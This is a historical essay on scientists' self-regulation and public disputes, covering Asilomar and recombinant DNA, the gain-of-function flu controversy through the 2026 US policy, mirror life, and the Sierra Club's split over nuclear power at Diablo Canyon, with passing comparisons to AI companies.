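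The universities' last big fight was over preemption, the overriding of local rules by a federal standard, which AI companies would seek from Congress almost fifty years later. Harvard and other universities lobbied intensively for a preemption clause, according to Chira's *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*. The bill the committee approved in March 1978 would have let a city set stricter rules only if it needed them to protect local health or the environment. Kennedy wanted to let cities set stricter rules freely, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* explains, and the two chambers never agreed on a law. He eventually withdrew support from his own bill, so private companies escaped federal regulation of this research altogether.

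The NIH then loosened its rules in steps. In December 1977 it held a crowded meeting to consider this (Carlson and Goldhaber, *Recombinant DNA*, 1977). By the end of 1978 it had relaxed the limits on work with *E. coli* in particular. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of containment, and it relaxed the guidelines again the next year. Distillations describes them as "nonmandatory" from then on, which seems to go too far, because a Federal Register notice (1996) shows the agency still overseeing research under its guidelines.

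### Insulin and the new companies

Boyer signed the call for a pause in July 1974. In April 1976 he and a young investor, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech to make drugs with the same technique. Like the founders of AI companies who worried about AI, he both urged caution about a technology and set out to commercialize it, in his case within two years, though Genentech did not claim safety as its purpose.

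The guidelines affected how researchers made the first product. Those who wanted to clone the natural human insulin gene needed a P4 laboratory, since natural human DNA might carry a hidden virus. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his experiments to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare centre. Boyer instead paid chemists in California to build an artificial insulin gene, which could not carry a hidden virus and which the guidelines did not restrict. Genentech's bacteria were making insulin by September 1978.

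In early 1977 a researcher at Boyer's university cloned a rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the team learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones for several weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory found that among the young scientists racing for insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Stanford had defended its patent by saying that licences would make companies obey the guidelines, but no licence was in force to restrain this group, and competition gave it a strong reason to hurry.

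When Genentech first sold shares to the public in October 1980, the share price doubled at once. Berg learned the same day that he had won a Nobel Prize.

The dispute also helped Cambridge attract biotechnology companies. In 1980 Biogen, a company founded by scientists including Gilbert, was looking for an American site. Its finance chief considered the nearby cities of Somerville and Malden but preferred Cambridge, despite its stricter rules, because "the battle" there was over. Biogen helped revive the city's ordinance, which Cambridge had repealed by accident in 1978. Another firm, Ptashne's Genetics Institute, met angry residents in Somerville and Boston, which had no rules, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. Vellucci told its chief executive beforehand that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company to come.

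David Clem, who voted on the issue as a councillor in 1976 and later developed biotechnology buildings, told GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) that companies came because the rules were settled. That is probably part of the explanation, but Biogen's own papers show that it also insisted on being close to MIT and Harvard. The ordinance may therefore have had more influence on which side of a city boundary the firms chose than on whether they came to the area.

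### Two readings of Asilomar

On one reading, the scientists took a possible danger seriously, tested it, and relaxed the rules when it turned out to be small. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, points to hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years without a documented hazard to public health. Biologists also found that species exchange genes in nature, so the laboratory crossings were less novel than people feared. In the late 1970s they discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, which made a stray animal gene unlikely to work in *E. coli*.

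The record now supports this reading on safety, but there was less evidence when the rules changed. Berg drafted a new letter in February 1978 saying that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. If each study had carried a one in a thousand chance of a serious accident, there would still have been a 78 per cent chance of seeing none in 250 (0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). Those studies had also taken place under the containment that the NIH was about to loosen. The findings about K12 were a better argument because they explained why an accident was unlikely, though they gave little information about other microbes.

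Krimsky and the historian Susan Wright instead argue that scientists kept control of the technology by narrowing the question to laboratory accidents, which only scientists could claim to understand. Another historian, Charles Weiner, said Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). Once the question was whether a germ might escape, evidence about K12 could close the debate without any discussion of weapons, human engineering or who would own the results. Wright called Congress's failure to regulate private work a "non-decision".

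Berg replies that those uses lay far in the future in 1975 and that the organisers had to deal with experiments people were about to do. His reply is fair for human genetic engineering but not for commerce, since the patent application was already on file. He partly concedes his critics' point about motive, writing that the participants had a stake in not "leaving the rules for conducting the research to be set by others". The 1977 campaign fits that motive, because scientists who had asked for national rules fought the bill that would have given non-biologists a majority.

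The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Berg's is about whether the relaxed rules were safe, while Krimsky and Wright's is about who was allowed to decide and about what. The Cambridge case comes closest to testing both. Eight people with no stake in the research, including Krimsky, studied the danger for months and reached nearly the same answer as the scientists, which suggests that the scientists' safety judgement was not merely self-serving. But the group's rules also covered private laboratories, which the scientists' rules had not, and included monitoring of workers' health. Involving outsiders delayed the research somewhat and added precautions, but did not stop it.

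In 2026, King told GBH News that he would have liked the rules to be stronger, but that they were a step forward for public health and had not stopped his colleagues from becoming "millionaires and billionaires".

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to reconsider the legacy of the 1975 conference. The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy organised the meeting, called "The Spirit of Asilomar", with the Science History Institute in Philadelphia. According to the institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, the programme included biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms and the economics of biotechnology. The organisers restored most of the topics Baltimore had taken off the 1975 agenda and brought in a group of younger participants.

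Opinions of the original meeting still differed. Baltimore told Distillations that "things would have been a lot worse" without it. In *Taking responsibility*, a *Science* essay for the anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argued that scientists' self-regulation had protected their autonomy in the short run but bred "reactive distrust". Naomi Kosmehl, a campaigner with Save Our Seeds who attended the new meeting on a grant for young leaders, was also harsh about that meeting. She summed up its spirit as "Move fast, don't ask questions" in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (Kosmehl, 2025).

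One speaker had changed his mind about who should decide, and told reporters that researchers should not be the only people with a say, according to Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). He also doubted that anyone could repeat the 1975 meeting. A pause had worked when few laboratories could do the experiments, but the tools are now cheap and widespread. The stakes also seemed to him much higher, with proposals such as "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image molecules.

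## Virologists divided over dangerous experiments, 2011 to 2026

The biologists at Asilomar had worried about making a germ dangerous by accident, but in 2011 two teams of influenza researchers deliberately gave the bird flu virus H5N1 a new ability. H5N1 had killed more than half of the fewer than 600 people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a version that spread between ferrets in neighbouring cages. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. Experiments that give a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily, became known as gain-of-function research.

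Supporters and critics of this work worked in the same profession. The NIH had paid for both studies, and the teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, where their critics also published. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the American government, asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. One fear was that terrorists might use those details, according to Kazinform's *Virus experiments risk unleashing global pandemic, study warns*.

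The next month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments could discuss them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier publish. The pause lasted a year. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, dates its end to January 2013, a month before the American government issued new rules for such work.

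By then the argument was more about whether to do the experiments than whether to publish them. In 2013, 22 virologists wrote to the same two journals to say they wanted to do similar work on H7N9, another deadly bird flu. Sylvester (2014) observed in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen* that they gave much the same reasons as the H5N1 researchers had.

### What the experiments were for

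Supporters argued that the experiments gave warning, because some virologists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread between mammals and the ferret studies showed that it could. They said that if researchers knew which changes gave the virus that ability, officials could look for them in infected birds, kill flocks sooner and choose better strains for vaccines. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, was still making this case in 2017, when he called the work "important in helping us identify, understand, and develop strategies" against dangerous germs (The Verge Today, 2017).

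The European Society for Virology objected when the Dutch government demanded that Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, replied that the work did not help anyone to develop vaccines or drugs, partly because nobody can predict flu outbreaks. The society's president, Giorgio Palù, answered that he had no wish to enter "the scientific quarrel" and objected only to the use of export law, as Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research* reports. The two positions were compatible, since Palù was defending scientists' freedom from a clumsy regulation and Wain-Hobson was asking whether this experiment was worth doing.

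Health agencies now check H5N1 samples for changes that laboratory studies have linked to spread in mammals, which supports the case for the experiments. But such warnings are useful only if somebody can act on them. When the virus got into American dairy cows, it spread for months before anyone identified it there in March 2024, because hardly anybody was testing cows. At least in that outbreak, the problem was a lack of samples rather than a lack of knowledge about which changes to look for.

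### Risk estimates millions of times apart

In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, and Alison Galvani of Yale estimated the risk of laboratory infections. American records suggested that about two workers were infected for every 1,000 years that a high-containment laboratory operated. Ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. "We are not saying this is going to happen," Lipsitch told reporters, according to Kazinform, but he thought that even a small chance of a pandemic should weigh heavily.

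Later that year Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a physician who studies biosecurity, estimated that one infected worker would have a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the infection rate to get each laboratory's yearly chance of causing a pandemic, roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Because a flu pandemic could kill millions of people or more than a billion, they calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for every year that one laboratory did such work.

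Fouchier replied in the same journal, *mBio*. He estimated that an infection would escape from his laboratory about once in 33 billion years.

Lipsitch and Inglesby had used the average record of many laboratories. Fouchier started from the precautions in his own, where vaccinated staff wore breathing equipment and had antiviral drugs available, and he lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution. This method works only if precautions fail independently. Suppose that five precautions each stop nine out of ten of the accidents that reach them. If they fail independently, one accident in 100,000 gets through. But if one accident in 1,000 defeats all five at once, about one in 1,000 gets through. Such accidents have happened. In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, because colleagues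 had sent samples they believed were dead to laboratories with fewer safeguards.

The average has weaknesses too. It rests on four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, none of them with flu, and none of the infected workers passed the germ on. But chance alone is unlikely to make a rate based on four cases wrong by more than a factor of about four, and the two estimates differ by a factor of millions. Nearly all of that gap comes from Fouchier's assumption about how precautions combine, and the anthrax accident is evidence against that assumption. His laboratory was probably safer than average, but nobody could show that it was millions of times safer.

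The NIH later commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to write a long study of the risks. The 2016 study mostly compared the risks of different experiments and did not try to estimate absolute risk, because laboratories had recorded too little about human error.

### Two statements in one month

The anthrax scare was one of three accidents that came to light in the summer of 2014. The CDC had also sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH's campus. Eighteen scientists who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a statement on 14 July as the Cambridge Working Group (2014). They included Lipsitch, Inglesby, David Relman of Stanford and the Nobel laureate Richard Roberts. More than 300 others eventually signed.

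The Cambridge Working Group wanted scientists to curtail experiments that create new potential pandemic germs until there had been an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits and a comparison with safer alternatives. It suggested a modern version of the Asilomar conference as a starting point. The group wrote that laboratory accidents were happening more than twice a week, according to *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*, an article from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. That figure counted every reported loss or possible release of a regulated germ, and very few of those incidents infected anyone.

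Avian Flu Diary (2014), a blog that followed the dispute closely, noted that the NIH had not asked the government's biosecurity board to meet for two years and had released 11 of the board's members the day before the Cambridge statement appeared. Several signers had served on the board, so the critics were partly replacing a forum they had lost.

Later in July, 36 scientists from several countries responded as a group called Scientists for Science. Fouchier and Kawaoka both signed its statement, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*. In the statement, which the Columbia virologist Vincent Racaniello published on his blog, the group maintained that research on dangerous germs can be safe and is essential. It also argued that the results are often unexpected and build up over time, which makes it hard to weigh risks and benefits accurately. That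 argument is fair, but it does not support the group's confidence that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Most of the 18 Cambridge founders studied epidemics, policy or other microbes, while their opponents were mainly virologists whose own work was at stake. But Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, signed both statements. In a comment in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), he and a colleague who had signed only the Cambridge statement wrote that they saw important benefits in the work, worried about its safety, and had never supported a moratorium. They thought the most important thing the two groups shared was a call for discussion.

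The Cambridge group succeeded quickly. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers already doing them to stop. The pause affected 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted 10 of them. Charles Stack, a charter member of the Cambridge group, supported the pause in a letter published by NIH (2014). He urged the government to spend the money on a universal flu vaccine and on looking for dangerous germs in animals and people.

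In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause. Under a new framework, a panel in the health department would review any proposal likely to create an enhanced pandemic germ before the government funded it. The panel met in private, and its approval of new flu experiments by Fouchier and Kawaoka became public in 2019. By 2021 it had reviewed only three projects. The Cambridge group had won a three-year pause, two public symposia, a risk study and a formal review, but no public comparison of each experiment with safer alternatives. Scientists for Science had lost time on a few projects but kept the principle that the government could fund the work.

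### Covid moves the question to Congress

The biosecurity board began reconsidering the rules in January 2020 but paused so that its members could work on the pandemic, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023). The dispute soon moved elsewhere.

On 6 February 2020 the staff of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, circulated a draft statement that supported Chinese scientists and warned that "conspiracy theories" would create fear and prejudice. *A Statement in support of the scientists, public health and medical professionals* (2021), which the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained through a public records request, lists EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, as the first signer. EcoHealth had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for studies of bat coronaviruses. *The Lancet* published the statement that month with 27 signers and no mention of this funding, and printed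 a fuller account of Daszak's interests in June 2021. Whatever the virus's origin, the omission hurt the defenders of this research, because a scientist with a stake in the answer had helped to label the question illegitimate.

In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote to *Science* that Covid-19 could still have had a natural origin or come from a laboratory accident, and that both possibilities deserved a proper investigation. Lipsitch and Relman signed, and so did Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher whose projects the 2014 pause had interrupted. The letter might have reunited the two camps, but that same month Rand Paul, a Republican senator, accused Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded most such work, of paying for gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci denied it. They disagreed partly because Fauci was using the narrow definition in the 2017 framework and Paul the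 everyday one.

After that, a scientist's view of the experiments could look partisan. Republicans in Congress held hearings, including one in 2022 at which Richard Ebright, a chemist and founding member of the Cambridge group, testified in favour of tighter control. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, argues in *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* that conspiracy theories about the coronavirus often drive the opposition to gain-of-function research. This describes some of the politicians fairly well, but not Lipsitch, Relman or Ebright, who had made their case five years before Covid appeared.

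The origin of Covid matters less to the dispute over enhanced flu viruses than either side supposed. If Covid came from an animal market, those flu viruses would be as dangerous as before. If it came from a laboratory, a worker might have caught an unaltered virus that a colleague had collected from a bat, which would raise concerns about the safety of fieldwork as much as about gain-of-function experiments. A World Health Organization panel concluded in 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal source, but that it could not rule out a laboratory source because China had not supplied the records the panel needed.

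Defenders of the research lost the trust of Republicans, and EcoHealth lost its federal funding in 2024. After years of discussion in specialist panels, the Cambridge group's cause gained the support of Republicans, who were about to take power, but the group's members lost control over what others did in the name of that cause.

### From review to prohibition

The biosecurity board resumed its work and proposed wider rules in early 2023, partly because of Covid. The 2017 framework covered only germs that were both highly contagious and highly lethal, but the Covid virus had caused a catastrophe while killing only a small fraction of the people it infected.

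In May 2024 the White House issued a policy based partly on the board's proposals. The policy was also a response to concern about American-funded studies in Wuhan that had altered distant relatives of the Covid virus, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). It was narrower than an earlier draft that many scientists had attacked. Some researchers wanted to go further and create an independent agency to decide on risky experiments, according to a news summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ, 2024).

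The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told his officials to replace the policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts thought it so vague that it might stop useful and fairly safe studies. In June the NIH told everyone it funded to check their projects for such research by the end of the month, according to the University of Maine.

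The replacement took more than a year. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026 and replaces all earlier policies on such research. It bans federal funding for work with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist drugs, and bringing back an extinct one.

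| | 2017 framework | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments covered | Those likely to create an enhanced pandemic germ | A broader version of the same, plus risky work on a long list of germs and toxins | Work on any harmful microbe or toxin that could lead to one of seven outcomes |
| Who judges a proposal | A health department panel | The researcher's institution and the funding agency, with a department review for the riskiest work | The institution, then a single review body for the whole government |
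| Most dangerous experiments | Government may fund them after review | Government may fund them after review | Government may not fund them |

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research and said it fulfilled a pledge from his confirmation hearing. How much the policy prohibits depends on a judgement of probability. Officials may not fund a study with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but they may fund one that "could potentially" have that outcome if the review body is satisfied. Under a footnote to the ban, reviewers should also weigh the possible benefit for medicines and vaccines, which is hard to reconcile with a ban. Researchers often adapt human viruses to infect mice so that they can test drugs, and this changes the range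 of hosts the viruses can infect. A strict reviewer could forbid this work, while a lenient one could decide that it would cause no serious harm.

Lipsitch likewise said that the ways of implementing the policy ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should pay for safer facilities and training and not risk prohibiting useful work.

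The early results support some of this criticism. About 40 projects that officials stopped in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, which makes it very different from the flu viruses that started the argument. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that such projects must wait until the agency issues its own guidance. The policy gives a deadline of 17 November 2026 in one place but allows agencies 180 days in another, which would mean January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of new rules that includes an NIH notice of 16 November, still showed the guidance as pending.

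The ban does not cover privately funded research, and the policy's drafters acknowledge that only Congress could extend it that far. Congress left the same gap for genetic engineering companies in the 1970s. The NIH is also replacing the rules that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them from recombinant DNA to all biological hazards.

Critics of the 2011 experiments often recommended tracking wild viruses as the safer way to prepare for a pandemic, as Stack did in 2014. The politicians who took up the critics' cause have since restricted that work too. In October 2026 the NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban was at odds with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

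### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published an article in *Science* asking colleagues not to create mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. Immune systems, and the viruses and other microbes that prey on bacteria, recognise their targets largely by shape. The scientists therefore feared that a mirror bacterium could evade both and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought nobody could build one for at least a decade.

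Some of the signers had been trying to make a mirror cell themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had held a grant to work towards one and gave the project up. Craig Venter and John Glass, who had led the making of the first cell with a synthetic genome, also signed. So did Relman and Inglesby from the Cambridge group.

Timing helped scientists agree about mirror cells. Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their flu experiments before the public argument began, so accepting the critics' case would have meant disowning their own work. Nobody had made a mirror cell, and few careers or companies depended on making one. The people who were worried also spent months talking to the people doing the work before either group said anything in public, so both signed the same document. Researchers lost little by giving up the cell, because chemists can already make mirror-image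 molecules without living cells. These molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Flu researchers could not get the knowledge they wanted as easily from another source, or at least thought they could not.

An experiment is much easier to renounce when it is ten years away. The inventors of recombinant DNA also agreed to a pause, and one of them founded a company within two years.

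So far the agreement on mirror cells has largely held, and no counterpart to Scientists for Science seems to have formed. Scientists have disagreed about which earlier steps to restrict, because some tools that would help make mirror-image drugs would also bring a mirror cell closer. They also disagree about whether to impose a ban now, Huxiu reports. No government has yet passed a law banning the research. The American policy of July 2026 denies federal money for creating mirror organisms, but only in a footnote to the first of its seven outcomes. The prohibition began with researchers but now depends on the same policy that has divided virologists, and a later president could withdraw that policy.

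## The Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and nuclear power, 1963 to 2026

Unlike the biologists and virologists, who argued over their own experiments, the Sierra Club divided over a technology that other people were building. Most early members of the club, a San Francisco conservation society founded in 1892, were hikers and mountain climbers. In the 1950s and early 1960s, many members welcomed nuclear power because it would replace hydroelectric dams, which flood valleys. A reactor needs only a few hundred acres and a supply of cooling water.

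David Brower, the club's executive director from 1952, used this argument when the government proposed a dam inside Dinosaur National Monument. *Battle for Bodega Bay* (Wellock 1992) describes how he suggested nuclear power as a substitute. A decade later, an economist testifying for the club against two dams in the Grand Canyon told Congress that neither would be as efficient as a nuclear plant. William Siri, a biophysicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, became the club's president in the mid-1960s. He called nuclear power "one of the chief long-term hopes for conservation", according to High Country News.

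The first doubts arose over Bodega Head, a peninsula north of San Francisco where the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) planned to build a reactor. The Sierra Club's directors objected to the damage to the scenery but chose not to question the safety of nuclear power. David Pesonen, a young editor on the club's staff, did question it, and he left and formed his own group. PG&E withdrew in 1964 after it emerged that the San Andreas Fault ran under the site. The company had lost $4 million, and it resolved to consult conservationists about its next reactor.

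### The bargain over the dunes

In 1963 PG&E announced that it would triple its generating capacity within a decade, mostly by building reactors on the coast. It bought 1,121 acres of the Nipomo Dunes, which the Sierra Club wanted as a state park. Siri and a small group of allies asked the company to look elsewhere. According to Schrepfer's *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985* (1992), PG&E agreed verbally to free the dunes for a park if the club would accept a reactor at Diablo Canyon, farther up the coast.

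Siri put the bargain to the directors in May 1966. He and Kathy Jackson, a local member, described Diablo as a "treeless slot", although neither had been inside the canyon. The board approved it 9 to 1, with two abstentions. Frederick Eissler, a teacher who already doubted that reactors were safe, voted against it.

Martin Litton, a director who had missed the meeting, then showed people his photographs of the canyon, which was full of large oaks. Jackson called the photographs "a complete revelation". Brower had asked the board only for more time, but the photographs and Eissler's arguments turned him against the plan.

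Both sides argued their case to members in a bulletin that the Sierra Club (1967) rushed into print. Siri and the photographer Ansel Adams wrote that Californians were doubling their use of electricity every decade, so the plants had to go somewhere. They argued that if PG&E built inland, cooling towers for a plant of Diablo's size would evaporate more than 180,000 acre-feet of water a year, about 220 million cubic metres, and the state would need more dams to supply it. Their opponents answered that PG&E had made no binding promise to spare the dunes, which other companies also threatened. The opponents called Diablo the only long stretch of coast between Mexico and Humboldt County that no road or railway had spoiled.

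More than 50 members had petitioned for a referendum, the first in the club's history. They drafted a question on whether to leave Diablo alone until the state had a plan for the whole coast. The board replaced it with its own resolution, which began with a promise to preserve the dunes, so members could not endorse that promise without also accepting the reactor. In April 1967 members upheld the board by 11,341 votes to 5,225.

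Brower's allies won a majority on the board a year later, and in December 1968 the directors resolved to oppose the plant and asked the members to confirm the change. Brower took leave from his job to run for the board. In April 1969 the members rejected his slate by three to one and also voted down the motion against the plant. He resigned in May, and Siri seconded the motion to accept his resignation.

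### What the quarrel was about

Litton cared most about the site. Brower did too at first. In 1973 he told Mother Earth News that as late as 1969 he had been saying, "No, not there … put it somewhere else on the California coast." In the same interview he described atomic energy as the major issue between him and the board. The remark about the site is more believable, because by 1973 he was a leading opponent of reactors and had no reason to pretend he had turned against them late. Schrepfer thinks he was turning against the technology by the time he left.

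Eissler had objected to nuclear power from the start but found few allies. In 1966 he asked Siri to send members an article on radioactive contamination, and Siri refused because he thought few members could judge it. The opponents' statement to members in 1967 began with the scenery and the marine life, so the members never voted on nuclear power itself.

The two sides differed more deeply over growth. Brower told the board in September 1966 that more electricity would bring more industry and more people, and that the club could help limit both. Siri replied that only a worldwide disaster would stop demand from rising. Adams wanted conservationists to plan for growth because they could not prevent it. The members rejected Brower, but they do not seem to have done so out of caution. In a poll reported by Sports Illustrated's *Brower Power Awaits the Verdict* (1969), 85 per cent of them wanted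 the club to do more and do it faster.

Brower's spending and manner had worried the older directors for years. The club's budget had grown from $75,000 in 1952 to nearly $3 million, much of it for expensive picture books. In October 1968, Adams and two colleagues accused him of financial irresponsibility and insubordination. Edgar Wayburn, then the club's president, told Sports Illustrated that the talk of bankruptcy was a "red herring", but he objected to Brower's "end runs around the board". Brower admitted that he had not kept the directors informed.

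Historians disagree about which of these mattered most. Stephen Fox thought the quarrel was essentially about money, while Douglas Strong thought Brower's stand on Diablo caused his downfall. The timing suggests the quarrel began over Diablo, because the board first limited Brower's power to spend in September 1966, when he had just come out against the plant and the club's deficit was still small.

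The best evidence of why Brower lost is the swing between two elections. Members elected his allies in 1968 and rejected his slate in 1969. In between, his allies had gone back on the club's agreement with PG&E, which Schrepfer says angered the members. The deficit had also grown, and the ballots don't show why members voted as they did. But the campaign against him was largely about whether the club kept its word and whether its staff obeyed its board. The dispute over the canyon caused the split, and the question of who could speak for the club decided who left. The danger of reactors played a small part in either.

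### Friends of the Earth and the club's reversal

Brower and some of his allies founded Friends of the Earth in San Francisco in 1969. It made opposition to economic growth central to its programme, and in 1971 it sponsored a meeting in France that called for all reactors to be shut down until they were proved safe. Maynard Munger, an estate agent who ran against Brower's slate, had already told Sports Illustrated that he believed in setting up a "bad guy" so that the "good guy" could get what he wanted. Sociologists would later call the benefit that moderates get from a more radical group a positive radical flank effect.

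For several years the Sierra Club did not join Friends of the Earth in opposing nuclear power. Its directors voted twice in 1972 not to oppose it. Brower came to one of their meetings as an ordinary member and asked them to support a California ballot measure for a five-year moratorium on new plants. They took no position, and the measure failed.

Both groups then changed their minds, partly because of hearings on reactor safety in 1972 and 1973. They belonged to a coalition of about sixty organisations that used the hearings to challenge the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group from Harvard and MIT, supplied the technical expertise. The hearings dealt with the emergency cooling system, which floods a reactor's core if a pipe breaks. Questioning showed that the commission's assurances rested on computer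 models that nobody had tested in a working plant. The commission tightened its rules, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

In November 1973 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that government geologists had found a fault, the Hosgri, about two and a half miles from the unfinished reactors at Diablo Canyon. PG&E had designed the reactors for an earthquake of magnitude 6.75. Geologists thought the fault could produce one of magnitude 7.5, which would release about thirteen times as much energy.

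In 1974 the club's board voted to oppose new reactors until the problems of safety, waste and the theft of bomb material were resolved. Schrepfer dates the vote to early in the year, but *Nuclear Power*, the Sierra Club's current policy page, dates it to December. The board overruled its own energy committee, on which Siri sat. Brower, who spoke in the debate, called the question a moral one. In the resolution, the board also blamed "unnecessary economic growth", a phrase that is not in the current version.

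Friends of the Earth did much to make nuclear power a national issue, with a great deal of help from scientists and local groups. The Sierra Club changed its mind about nuclear power mainly because of evidence about pumps and faults. Even then, it kept to its 1966 bargain and did not oppose the Diablo plant itself until May 1979, two months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

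### Hearings, courts and the law of 1976

Opponents challenged the plant in one venue after another. Eissler formed a group that argued before the state's Public Utilities Commission in 1967 that engineers could not guarantee the reactor's containment would hold in a meltdown. The commission approved the plant anyway. The Sierra Club joined a more successful case in another state. In 1971 a federal court sided with the club and two other groups, ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission must weigh environmental effects before licensing any reactor. The agency issued almost no licences for more than a year while it rewrote its procedures.

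In June 1976, Californians voted about two to one against Proposition 15, which the club supported. The measure would have halted new nuclear plants, and eventually closed existing ones, unless two-thirds of the legislature certified their safety and waste disposal. Days before the vote, legislators passed a milder law as an alternative. It barred new reactors until the federal government had a permanent way to dispose of their spent fuel, but exempted those already under construction, including Diablo's.

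PG&E sued, arguing that federal law preempted the state's. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for California. It held that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but that a state may refuse a plant for economic reasons, such as the unknown cost of storing waste. By then the law had stopped Sundesert, a desert plant planned by San Diego's utility. The statute the campaigners gained, despite losing the ballot, has lasted fifty years.

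Opponents failed to stop the Diablo Canyon plant. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group that began by protesting against the Vietnam War, contested its licences from 1973. The Abalone Alliance, an anti-nuclear network, tried to occupy the site, and in September 1981 police arrested about 1,900 people at a two-week blockade. Days later PG&E admitted that its engineers had used the wrong blueprints and installed safety equipment backwards. The NRC ordered an inquiry, and PG&E postponed the start. The NRC granted a full-power licence in 1984, and a federal court rejected the Mothers' claim that the evacuation plans ignored earthquakes. The first reactor began commercial operation in May 1985 and the second the following March.

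### Did the movement end reactor orders?

American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975. They later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, and none placed a new order between 1978 and the 2000s. Orders collapsed before the mass protests began in 1977 and before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so neither can have caused the collapse.

Slower growth in demand fits the dates much better. Siri's forecast that electricity use would double every decade implied growth of about 7 per cent a year. After the 1973 oil crisis, use grew by a little over 2 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about thirty years. Utilities that had ordered plants for the old rate had far too many. They also cancelled coal-fired plants, which no comparable national movement opposed.

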